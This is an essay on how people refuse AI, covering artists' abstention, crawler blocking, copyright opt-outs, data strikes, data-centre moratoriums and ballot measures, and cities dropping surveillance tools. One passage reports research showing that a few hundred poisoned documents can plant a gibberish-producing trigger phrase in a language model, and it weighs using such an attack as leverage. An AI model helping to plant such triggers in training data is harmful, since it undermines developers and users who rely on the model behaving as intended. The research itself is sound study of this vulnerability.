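Artists still encountered AI in their work even if they abstained from using it. Forty-five percent came across AI-generated images in their practice every day, and some clients supplied such images for the artist to develop. A third said people now expected them to work faster. Software companies kept adding AI to the artists' tools, so one designer had stopped updating Photoshop and an illustrator had dropped Adobe's products entirely. Artists also had to prove they had abstained, and one recorded the making of most pieces in case someone accused them of using AI.

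The survey also helps explain why individual refusal, though common, gives artists little bargaining power. Of the respondents, 57% said AI had weakened their individual negotiating position. Although 38% worked in a field with organised labour, only 12% were members of a labour organisation. An employee who refuses alone can lose the job to someone who doesn't refuse, or to the software. The artists who could afford to refuse often had customers who wanted them to, such as buyers at conventions that ban AI art. One illustrator said many clients came partly because of the refusal.

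Taylor and colleagues interviewed queer artists, eight of whom had never used generative AI, and similarly conclude that non-use is a collective form of resistance that takes continuing effort. Moderators of online art communities contribute to that effort by restricting AI-generated posts, which gives people who abstain somewhere to show their work.

### Blocking crawlers

Writers and artists who publish online can also try to keep their existing work away from AI developers. They usually do this with robots.txt, a text file that lists which parts of a site may be visited by crawlers, the programs that automatically collect web pages. The convention dates from 1994 and is voluntary, so a site's owner can use it to ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay away but not to block it.

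The number of websites blocking AI crawlers grew quickly after developers published the crawlers' names in 2023. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reviews the main measurements. Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute found that 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that, within about a year, sites had fully restricted roughly 5% of the text in C4, a popular collection of training text, and more than 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. Another study found that the growth in blocking later slowed, and that a small but increasing number of sites explicitly invited AI crawlers.

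Bots comply unevenly with robots.txt. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested compliance by changing the file on real websites. One version asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, another allowed them into only part of the site, and the strictest barred most bots from the whole site. A bot that visits rarely would pass the first test without ever reading the file, so the study compared each bot's behaviour with its behaviour under the site's ordinary file. Bots complied less with stricter instructions. On a scale where 1 means full compliance, crawlers for AI search scored between 0.35 and 0.90 depending on the instruction, and 0.64 overall. Compliance across all AI crawling could be lower, since a bot that hides its identity doesn't appear under its own name in such results.

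Cloudflare, an American company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, can enforce a site's refusal to be crawled because it sits between the crawler and the site. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers, which made crawling opt-in rather than opt-out, even for site owners who had never heard of robots.txt. The block works only against crawlers that Cloudflare can recognise. In August the company accused the AI search firm Perplexity of disguising its crawler to get around blocks, which Perplexity disputed.

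Many site owners want to refuse some AI uses and allow others. A newspaper may object to training but want an AI search engine to send it readers. Cloudflare has therefore added a line to robots.txt where owners can state separate preferences for search, for training and for "AI input", which means using a page to answer a particular question. It announced that it would insert this line for customers whose files it manages, though crawlers can ignore it, as they can the rest of the file.

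### Reserving copyright

In the EU such a request can have legal force. A 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to works, including a company, to copy them for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections). Rightsholders can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, and online they should do so in a machine-readable form. Research organisations may mine the works for scientific purposes even when rightsholders have opted out.

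The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rule. Developers that signed a voluntary code of practice have also promised to follow robots.txt.

The meaning of "machine-readable" is less settled. In 2021 LAION, a non-profit that compiled a huge list of online images for AI training, copied a picture by the German photographer Robert Kneschke, who sued. The picture agency's website had stated in ordinary English that automated copying was prohibited. A Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that this might be enough, since software can now read English. The appeal court ruled in LAION's favour in December 2025 and was not persuaded that software could have understood the statement in 2021. An artist who clearly refused in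 plain words could therefore have lost the right to object because the refusal was in the wrong format.

Even a correctly formatted reservation often covers only the website where it is posted, not copies of the work elsewhere. A photographer can put one on her own website, but her picture may also appear in a newspaper, on a fan's blog and in a shop's catalogue, and she doesn't control the files on those sites.

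This was one of the main objections in Britain, where commercial developers currently need permission because the copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed extending the exception to commercial AI training and letting rightsholders opt out, as in the EU. More than 1,000 musicians responded with an album of recordings of empty studios. The House of Lords repeatedly amended a data bill to make developers disclose what they had copied, but the government eventually agreed only to publish a report. Of respondents to the consultation's online survey, 3% supported the government's plan and 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case.

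People who reply to a consultation are not a random sample, and many of these respondents were creators with a direct interest. Their replies still had an effect. In its March 2026 report, the government said that an opt-out was no longer its preferred approach, but it did not choose another. This left in place the existing law, which as written is close to the opt-in that creators wanted.

In practice, British creators get less from it, because developers can train their models elsewhere. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company that makes an image generator. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training for lack of evidence that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the finished model was not itself an infringing copy.

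### Refusal and licensing deals

Some publishers have blocked AI crawlers and later sold AI companies access to their work. Neil Vogel, head of the American magazine publisher People Inc., said in 2025 that blocking crawlers had led AI companies to negotiate, and his company announced an agreement with Microsoft that November. *The New York Times* blocked OpenAI's crawler in August 2023, sued the company that December and licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025 for a reported $20 million or more a year.

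It is hard to tell how many deals refusal has caused. The Associated Press agreed a licence with OpenAI in July 2023, before OpenAI had told websites how to block its crawler. Developers also pay for convenient access and fresh news, and to avoid lawsuits. Vogel's account is more direct evidence, but he had a commercial interest in persuading other publishers that blocking works.

Payment for work that a developer has already taken has come mainly through the courts. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on books was lawful but that keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models, so the settlement compensated writers without removing their books from any model.

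Developers might manage without the sites that refuse. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models trained on all available web text with models trained only on text whose owners had not opted out through robots.txt. The second group had almost the same general knowledge, though it did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine when major publishers were missing. The researchers recommend that developers respect opt-outs, since doing so reduces performance only slightly. The same result is discouraging for people who opt out, because a refusal that barely affects a model gives its developer little reason to negotiate. The models were much smaller than commercial ones, and the performance gap could widen if more sites refuse.

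### Data leverage

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of what people can gain by withholding data. It defines data leverage as the power people have because computing technologies depend on data that humans generate. A group exerts this power by doing something with data that harms a company's technology or helps a competitor's, or by threatening to.

"Data Leverage" (Vincent et al., 2021) describes several ways people can use their data to put pressure on technology companies. In a data strike, people withhold their data, which leaves a company with less to train and run its systems on. In "conscious data contribution", they give their data to a competitor they prefer. The paper also includes data poisoning, which is sabotage rather than refusal.

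Strikes that rely on deletion don't change models that have already been trained unless a regulator intervenes. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. People who leave a service also often fail to delete their data. Vincent and colleagues cite a study of the dating app Grindr in which only a minority of those who deleted the app tried to close their accounts or remove their data.

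A company may also refuse to let people delete their contributions. In 2024 Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, agreed to supply OpenAI with its users' posts. Some users tried to delete or deface their answers in protest. The site suspended some of these users and restored the answers, which it could do because contributors had granted it a permanent licence.

The other difficulty is that extra data tends to add less and less to a model's performance, so a company with plenty can lose some with little effect. Vincent and colleagues suggest that strikers can partly overcome this by choosing what to withhold. If the most active reviewers of one film genre all left a streaming service, its recommendations for that genre could get much worse while the rest stayed the same. They also report a survey in which 30% of respondents said they had already stopped or changed their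 use of a technology in protest against a company. Many people seem willing to take part, but they would have to withhold the same kind of data at the same time.

### How many people have to take part

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) analyzes mathematically how much influence a coordinated group can have. Its model covers people who alter their data rather than withhold it, but it shows why the size of the group matters.

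Suppose that a freelancing website uses software to read résumés and label each person's skills. A group of freelancers wants the software to associate a harmless shared feature of their résumés, which the paper calls a signal, with a sought-after label. They include the signal in the résumés that the company trains on, paired with that label. The group succeeds if the trained software then gives the label to résumés that carry the signal. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate the resulting guarantee, which in the original paper's symbols is:

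S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ × ((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε)

- **S(α)** is the success rate: the probability that the software gives the wanted label to a randomly chosen résumé once someone has added the signal.
- **α** (alpha) is the fraction of people who take part.
- **ξ** (xi) is the most that the signal can already occur in everyone's ordinary data. A rare signal has a small ξ.
- **Δ** (delta) measures the competition from other labels. It is the largest lead that any rival label has over the wanted one, in ordinary data, among résumés with the signal.
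- **ε** (epsilon) is how far the software falls short of the best possible classifier for its training data. It is zero for a perfect one, and the formula requires it to be below one half.

The version published in 2023 subtracted ε/(1 − ε) as a separate term, and Hardt and colleagues corrected this in August 2024. The two versions agree when ε is zero.

Take a signal that occurs in 0.1% of ordinary résumés (ξ = 0.001), a rival label with a lead of 50 percentage points (Δ = 0.5) and a perfect classifier (ε = 0). If 1% of freelancers take part, then (1 − α)/α is 0.99/0.01, or 99. The guaranteed success rate is 1 − 99 × 0.001 × 0.5, which is about 95%. Smaller groups do worse:

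| Share taking part | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 98% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.05% | About 0% |

The group may still succeed when the theorem's guarantee is zero. With 1% taking part, a slightly imperfect classifier (ε = 0.05) lowers the guarantee to 94%. A common signal lowers it far more. If 2% of ordinary résumés already contain the signal, the guarantee falls to 1%, because the group's examples compete with so many others.

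The fraction of freelancers who join also affects recruitment. Hardt and colleagues assume that taking part has some cost and that people who stay out still get part of the benefit. If the cost is 0.2 and outsiders get 60% of the benefit, joining is worthwhile only when the success rate is above 0.2/(1 − 0.6), or 50%. In the example, the guaranteed success rate passes 50% once just over 0.1% of freelancers have joined. From then on, each person has a reason to join, but the first few have to act at a loss or find someone to pay them, a problem unions have long faced.

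*Performative Prediction* (2023) relates a group's success rate to its members' income. If a favourable label raises a freelancer's earnings by a given amount, members gain on average at least that amount multiplied by the success rate, provided the signal does not put off clients. If clients ignore the labels, members can gain nothing even when the group succeeds completely.

The same model suggests that a data strike is weaker than coordinated alteration. If a random 1% of freelancers withheld their résumés, the company would lose very little accuracy, just as health researchers lose little when a few typical patients opt out. A strike would have a larger effect only if the strikers differed from the people who remained, as the film reviewers would.

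### Tests of the theory

Hardt and colleagues tested their predictions on nearly 30,000 real résumés in more than 2,000 training runs. When the group could change both the résumé and its label, it succeeded with less than 0.5% of the dataset, or fewer than 125 résumés. But people can rarely choose the labels companies attach to them. When the group could change only the text, it needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the label it wanted, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. Even then, it could not reliably make that label the software's top prediction.

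Karan and colleagues later found that this success can be fragile when some members misunderstand the instructions. In some of their tests, enough mistakes reduced the success rate from 100% to just under 60%. A group that made up 0.25% of the dataset, with 10% of its members making mistakes, did better than a group twice that size with 40% making mistakes. An organiser may therefore gain more from explaining the plan clearly than from doubling the membership.

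Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) found in *Crowding Out the Noise* that differential privacy, a common privacy protection, also weakens collective action. Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one person. During training, the company caps the influence of each example and adds random noise, which obscures the group's combined signal as well as personal details. This is awkward for privacy campaigners, though a larger group can make up for some of the loss.

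### From small classifiers to large language models

The résumé experiments used small models that choose among ten skills. The same fraction could be much harder to reach for a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Half a percent of the résumé dataset was 125 documents. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, and half a percent of that is 75 billion, roughly the length of 750,000 novels. Developers also filter text, remove duplicates and give some sources more weight, whereas the theorem assumes that the company trains on whatever the group supplies. Most models then go through further training on material that the public did not write.

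The goal is different too. The résumé group wanted one label, and success was easy to count. An illustrator who wants a model to stop imitating her, or a writer who wants to be paid, has a goal that no label represents.

Some evidence suggests that a small group could disrupt a large model by tampering with its training data. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a few hundred malicious documents could make a language model produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase. The number hardly changed as the models and their training data grew, so the fraction needed fell. The largest of these models had 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and commercial models can be far bigger. The effect was also narrow. A group that wanted to use such an attack as leverage would have to tell the developer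 about it, and the developer could then look for the documents and remove them.

Withholding works better for people who own something scarce. The models trained without opted-out text lost little general knowledge, because many other sites contain the same facts, but they did worse in biomedicine without text from a few major publishers. Those publishers can ask for a high price. The researchers who wrote the articles usually can't, since many signed over their copyright when the journal accepted their work.

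## Withholding permission: local votes, moratoriums and public contracts

Communities may control whether an AI developer can build on a suitable site, even though they seldom have anything it wants to train on. A data centre needs a large plot of land and a lot of electricity, so a developer that has bought the land may still need the consent of a town council, a state agency and a power company. Residents can pressure these bodies whether or not they use AI themselves. Public bodies also buy AI, especially for surveillance, and some have cancelled contracts or passed laws against using it.

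### Where one "no" is enough

A large American data centre usually has to pass several veto points, which are stages at which a single body can stop the project by saying no. An individual consumer has no comparable power, because a company that loses one customer can keep serving the rest.

Data center developers often choose farmland or land meant for housing, so they start by asking the town or county to rezone the site for industry. They then need state permits for the exhaust from generators or gas turbines and for any water they discharge. The electricity company and the regional grid operator must agree to connect the site. Many developers also ask for a tax break, which gives local politicians another chance to refuse. Such divided authority also helped the American opponents of nuclear power whom Kitschelt studied.

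In many states a rezoning is local legislation, so residents can petition to force a referendum on it and overrule the council. The petition may need very few signatures. In Wilmington, Ohio, opponents of a proposed $6 billion data centre needed 1,122 valid signatures to challenge the rezoning of four parcels of land. They filed 1,529, according to *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, a running list by the American elections reference site Ballotpedia. On 3 November 2026 voters rejected all four rezonings.

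Other petitions never reached the voters. The town clerk of Marana, Arizona, ruled about 2,800 signatures invalid because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the properties. A judge decided that residents of Independence, Missouri, could not hold a referendum on a data centre's tax incentives. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed an ordinance regulating data centres to avoid a vote after a petition against it gathered 700 signatures. The mayor, who had voted for repeal, pointed out that the council could pass it again at the next meeting. If the council had waited for the referendum, the ordinance would have been suspended for five months.

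### The American campaign against data centres

Opponents of data centres won one of their earlier victories in Peculiar, Missouri, a town of about 6,000 people south of Kansas City. In 2024 the developer Diode Ventures proposed building a data centre there for about $1.5 billion. Opponents campaigned under the slogan "Don't Dump Data on Peculiar", and that October the town's aldermen removed data centres from the zoning code. Diode could then no longer apply to build one, so the aldermen did not have to find fault with the project itself.

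Data center cancellations over local opposition were still rare. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) cites the news site Heatmap's counts for American projects: two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. During 2026 the campaign spread from councils to ballots and state governments.

Voters in Monterey Park, a suburb of Los Angeles, approved a complete ban on data centres with 86% of the vote. The measure amended the land-use part of the city's plan.

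Maine's legislature went further and passed a bill to pause large data centre projects statewide. It would have covered new projects needing at least 20 megawatts of power until late 2027, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April 2026. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reports that she did so because it did not exempt one project with strong local support.

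An executive order made New York the first state to impose a moratorium, or temporary halt. The order paused state environmental permits for up to a year for data centres using 50 megawatts or more, about as much power as 40,000 American homes. It also directed the state's environment department to propose rules to follow the pause.

In Texas, the largest market, the state's utility regulator and main grid operator received orders on 3 August to audit large projects and temporarily halt new data centre connections, according to *Data Center Backlash Comes to Texas* (Gaus, 2026). The state's environmental regulator froze permits on 21 September, which also held up projects that planned to generate their own power. In October, Oregon froze air and water permits until July 2027. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) found that all 20 major-party candidates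 for governor in ten important data centre states wanted either a pause or stricter conditions, and each party's candidates split roughly evenly between the two.

Towns and counties moved faster than states. Brookings counted at least 100 local moratoriums in July, and the number was above 300 by October, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Some were very strict. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month moratorium and cut its power limit from 100 megawatts to one, according to Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*.

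### The November ballots

Voters decided 41 local measures on 3 November. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) classifies 40 of the results as favouring limits. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. All six measures decided earlier in the year also favoured limits, for a total of 46 out of 47. Reason's *Midterms 2026* (2026), written from preliminary results the morning after the November vote, also listed two Ohio cities as exceptions.

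The 40 results include quite different decisions:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Voters approved a full ban | 5 |
| Voters approved a partial ban | 12 |
| Voters approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Voters approved zoning rules, voter-approval rules or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Voters approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Voters rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
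| Voters rejected a rezoning or other step towards building | 6 |

Nine of the 40 results were therefore advisory, and only five were outright bans. The places that voted were also far from a random sample, because measures tend to reach the ballot where a project has already angered people, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio. The count is strong evidence that organised opponents win local votes, but weaker evidence of how the rest of the country would vote.

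More restrictions followed within days. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, reports that Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 2027 and that Boise, Idaho, introduced one with immediate effect. Boise had no applications for "mega data centers", so its moratorium did not delay any projects at the time.

### How much construction the refusals have stopped

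Estimates of the campaign's effect seem to conflict. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counted 16 projects stopped by community opposition between July and September 2026, up from seven in the same months of 2025. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts their combined value at $64 billion. Local governments formally denied seven and ruled out four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

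SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, estimated in October that moratoriums would have a much smaller effect. It examined projects with about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity in places with moratoriums (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor). It judged that only three, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be delayed. The firm expected 38 gigawatts to come online nationally in 2027.

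The moratoriums affected so little capacity mainly because of timing. Barkin and her co-authors explain that most of the capacity already had legal protection or would not need the paused approval until the moratorium had ended. For example, a six-month pause in 2026 would not delay a developer that needs a building permit in 2028.

Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) put third-quarter cancellations at about $130 billion, twice Relae's figure for the same quarter. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counts delays as well as cancellations in its *Q1 2026* report. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the project's second-quarter figures.

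| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relae | Projects stopped, July to September | 16 projects, $64 billion |
| Heatmap News | Investment cancelled, July to September | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Projects blocked or delayed, January to March | 75 projects, about $130 billion |
| TechSpot, from Data Center Watch | Projects blocked or delayed, April to June | 45 projects, $68 billion |
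| SemiAnalysis | Capacity in moratorium areas likely to be delayed, as of October | 2.3 of 21 gigawatts |

Announced investment is hard to convert into gigawatts because developers do not all include the chips in the price. The buildings, cooling and electrical equipment for a gigawatt cost very roughly $10 billion to $15 billion, and the chips can raise the total to around $50 billion. Relae's $64 billion could therefore represent about five gigawatts or little more than one. Heatmap found that only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, so it considers its own total an undercount.

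The 2.3 gigawatts are 11% of the capacity in moratorium areas but only 6% of what SemiAnalysis expected nationally in 2027, and some of the delayed capacity may have been due in other years. Spending on the $260 billion of projects that Heatmap counted as cancelled in 2026 would have been spread over several years, so dividing that figure by the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to spend in 2026 would overstate the share of the year's investment lost to refusals.

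Each estimate also omits something that another includes. SemiAnalysis's covers only moratoriums, so it omits projects that councils rejected outright in counties without one. It also excludes the permit freeze in Texas, the state with the most to lose. Relae's count leaves out projects that opponents delayed but did not stop, and Heatmap's leaves out some that state moratoriums stalled. The two main figures can both be accurate, because one measures projects that were stopped and the other measures projects that moratoriums are holding up.

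In SemiAnalysis's *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) discount many cancelled projects as unlikely to have been built soon. They argue that most had no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid. In April, the main Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts from large users, nearly five times the grid's record demand. Most of those projects will fail whatever residents do. An opposition group that defeats one is credited in a cancellation count even though the project might have collapsed anyway.

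Causes are hard to separate even in a single case. Fortune (2026) describes a 250-megawatt project in North Carolina whose developer blamed zoning changes that had delayed construction. Residents had also protested and petitioned against the project. The zoning changes may have been a response to this opposition, which could then have mattered more than the developer's explanation suggests.

All these groups have a commercial interest in the subject. Heatmap and Data Center Watch sell detailed information about local opposition, which is more valuable if opposition is a serious threat. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts to investors and technology companies, and was defending its own forecast against reports of widespread delays. But it also publishes examples that count against its general view, including a large campus for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. In March 2026 the state land office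 refused to let the project's gas pipeline cross public land. Three days later the state environment department, citing about 7,155 comments, ordered a public hearing on the project's gas-fired power plants. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029, blaming the permits, the pipeline and organised opposition together.

The effect on national capacity has so far been small, but it could grow. About three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states was already under construction by November, so refusals came too late to stop most of it. Barkin and colleagues expected 62.2 gigawatts of additions in 2028, most of which developers had not begun to build. Texas accounts for close to 30% of that. If Texas resumed issuing permits in December, the interruption would be fairly short, but waiting for new laws could extend the freeze to nearly a year.

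### Moving to another site

Stopping a data centre in one place does not necessarily reduce the total amount of computing. Suppose a developer wants 500 megawatts and applies to build the full amount in each of three counties because it expects some to refuse. Two refuse and the third accepts. A tally of cancellations would include two projects and 1,000 megawatts of lost capacity, even though the developer could still build the 500 megawatts it wanted.

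A refusal may not stop a project or even move it far. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously declined to annex the site of a proposed campus called Project Blue, denying it access to city water. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, kept the land, which lay outside the city, and planned to cool the computers with a system that used very little water. Residents had not stopped the project, but their opposition had led the developer to remove one of their main objections, the amount of water it would use.

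Iceotope argues that investment refused in one place goes elsewhere, though it sells cooling equipment and benefits if more data centres are built. None of the main counts includes data on whether cancelled projects move to another site, so nobody knows how often this happens. Moving is presumably easiest for a developer that has not yet bought equipment or secured a power supply. It is harder when neighbouring counties also refuse or a whole state stops issuing permits, because suitable land with enough electricity is scarce.

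A series of local refusals could also push projects towards communities that are less able to object, because petitions and hearings favour places where residents have spare time, lawyers and a responsive council. Brookings cites the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, where residents already at high risk of cancer feared pollution from its gas turbines. In October 2026 the Memphis council rejected an 18-month moratorium on a 6–6 vote, then passed a 135-day one by 7–5.

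### What residents object to

People can vote against a data centre without opposing AI. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* cites a poll in which 59% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their own community. That figure alone does not show how many dislike AI and how many would object to any enormous building nearby. According to Brookings, the most common worries in polls are environmental damage, costs and large technology companies setting up in people's "backyards". Some people also fear that AI will take jobs or give those companies too much power.

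Local complaints mostly concern practical effects. Latitude Media reports that opponents of a $1 billion project in Michigan cited water use, strain on the electricity grid, environmental damage and a lack of transparency. Companies often require local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, so residents may learn late who wants to build and how much water the site will use. A Sierra Club spokesman told S&P Global that recently abandoned projects in Virginia had tended to be close to homes.

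The ballot measures also restrict development and its public financing, while leaving companies free to train any model they like. According to Bonatesta, Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A measure in Port Washington, Wisconsin, which passed with 66%, requires a vote before the city creates a special tax district for any project costing $10 million or more, whether or not it is a data centre. Perry, Ohio, will allow certain tax incentives for the largest data centres only if developers offer financial guarantees.

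But the wording of a law doesn't always reflect its supporters' motives. American towns can regulate land, noise and water, but they have no obvious authority over how a company trains a chatbot. A council that tried to block a building because it feared unemployment or dangerous AI would risk losing in court, so residents who hate AI have good reason to talk about wells and electricity bills at a planning hearing. The five complete bans are also harder to explain by practical complaints alone, since they would exclude even a quiet data centre that covered its own costs.

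Opposition to AI is more explicit in Congress, which does have authority over it. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would pause large AI data centres until Congress passes "comprehensive AI legislation". The pause would be a way to get rules for AI itself. The bill has made little progress. Most local campaigning has been about the terms on which people will live beside a data centre.

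### The case for building and the case for oversight

Data centres bring construction work and can bring a lot of tax revenue, although they employ few people once running and tax breaks reduce what the community receives. Gaus credits them with keeping the American economy and its construction industry afloat over the previous year. A new data centre can hold down other customers' electricity bills if it pays a fair share of the cost of the grid, or raise them if the utility has to build new power stations and charges everyone for them. The effect depends largely on the contract.

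Another argument against local votes is that they exclude patients, students and businesses elsewhere who may benefit from the computing. Noise and traffic fall on the neighbours, and a referendum that counts only them could block a project whose total benefits exceed its costs. Supporters of data centres add that delay could help China overtake the United States in AI. President Trump said that communities opposed to data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor", as Uko (2026) reports in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*. The wider benefits would be a better reason to compensate the neighbours than to overrule them, and a town that can refuse a project is in a stronger position to ask for compensation.

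Brookings accepts that moratoriums can give communities time but argues that they do not replace oversight. A town that pauses construction for a year without gathering information will be no better able to judge the same proposal when the pause ends. Projects already under way will continue in the meantime. Brookings wants developers to disclose more, states to protect other electricity customers, and towns to negotiate agreements that commit companies to specific benefits. It opposes permanent bans, which it thinks could damage the digital economy if legislators draft them too broadly.

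Some moratoriums have led to the kind of work Brookings recommends. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month pause in August 2026 and drafted zoning rules, although the council was still arguing about them in November and sent part of the package back to its planning commission. San Angelo, Texas, now requires data centres to recirculate their cooling water and limits how much water they can add each year. The threat of refusal may also have made companies more open. Amazon's cloud business and Google have started to drop non-disclosure agreements, and developers have begun offering households credits towards their bills. Brookings does little to explain why companies would have offered any of this to towns that could not stop them.

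### Public bodies that refuse surveillance AI

A city can also withhold permission by declining to use an AI system in its own operations. People recorded by a police camera cannot boycott it, because they are not its customers, but they elect the council that pays for it.

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition software. Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020, and Portland also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public. Campaigners argued that the software misidentified darker-skinned people more often and would let the police track anyone who went outdoors.

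Several governments later loosened their bans or let them expire. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022, amid concern about a rise in murders. Virginia largely prohibited local police from using it in 2021 and allowed it under certain conditions a year later. California's ban on its use in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023. The bans in San Francisco, Boston and Portland were still in force in 2025.

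Police have also found ways around local rules on facial recognition. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, which restricts the technology, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In 2025 it found that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras for two years, although the city's rules allowed only searches for particular suspects. The police chief suspended the alerts.

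Refusals of automated licence-plate readers have spread much faster. These cameras photograph passing vehicles and record the time and place. The leading supplier, Flock Safety, uses AI to recognise a vehicle's make, colour and other features as well as its plate. Police use the records to find stolen cars, suspects and missing people. Many cities turned against Flock after learning that its network let distant police forces search their cameras, sometimes on behalf of federal immigration officers. In 2025, a Texas officer searched cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion.

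TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that 214 cities and counties had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. The count comes from Secure Justice, a group in Oakland, California, that campaigns against surveillance. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that has sued Norfolk, Virginia, over its cameras, launched its own database of cancelled contracts that month (King, 2026, *Institute for Justice Unveils New Database Tracking Cancelations*). Voters also rejected licence-plate readers in local ballots in November, according to Reason.

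Flock has said that more than 5,000 communities use its cameras, so the 214 departures amount to roughly 4%. The number leaving in a single month is more striking than the total. Cities can usually leave cheaply by letting a contract lapse, and their police can return to the methods they used before the cameras. By contrast, a council that rejects a data centre may give up millions of dollars in future taxes.

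A council's vote against a contract does not always end it. In May 2025 Denver's council unanimously rejected an extension of the city's Flock contract, but the mayor kept the cameras running and in October extended the arrangement without the council's approval. Cities that do leave Flock can still buy licence-plate readers from rival companies. Drivers whose town has removed its cameras may still pass others in the next town or in a shop's car park, and their local police may be able to ask for those records.

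## When refusal changes a deployment decision

A refusal can succeed formally without stopping the system. Denver's council, for example, voted against the city's licence-plate cameras, but they kept running. Judging whether refusal changed a deployment decision therefore requires finding out what the deployer did afterwards and why.

When the public refuses a system, deployers can cancel it, delay it, redesign it, make it optional, move it elsewhere or merely rename it. Most of the examples below come from three studies of disputed or abandoned algorithms: *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) and the collection of 43 disputes by Pi and colleagues.

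| What the deployer did | Example |
|---|---|
| Cancelled it | Apple dropped a plan to scan photos on iPhones for images of child sexual abuse |
| Delayed it | Missouri put off a new formula for deciding who qualifies for publicly funded care, after legal aid groups found errors in it |
| Redesigned it | HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, stopped analysing their faces |
| Made it optional | Microsoft left Recall off unless the user turned it on |
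| Moved it elsewhere | Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh |
| Renamed it | PredPol, which sold crime forecasts to police, became Geolitica |

Whether PredPol's software counts as abandoned depends on which customers one considers. Los Angeles police stopped using it, and a month later the company changed its name. But the company still had contracts with dozens of other American cities, many of which had never disclosed them. Johnson and colleagues count a product as abandoned if at least one customer dropped it, so PredPol's software qualifies. Chappidi and Singh use a stricter test that excludes systems their owners updated or brought back.

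Even a complete cancellation usually does not help people the system has already assessed. In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues examined, the systems' owners did not review past decisions. Employers did not reconsider rejected résumés, for example, and Oregon did not reopen the child welfare cases it had closed.

### Evidence that refusal was the cause

A change that follows a refusal may have happened for another reason. Timing is the easiest evidence to find. Oregon's Department of Human Services spent four years piloting an algorithm that estimated the risk of child maltreatment. In 2022 it decided to stop, two weeks after an Associated Press story about such tools and racial disparities. US Senator Ron Wyden had also contacted the department with questions as soon as the story appeared. After four years, the timing seems unlikely to be a coincidence, but it doesn't establish whether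 officials were responding to the story, to Wyden or to both.

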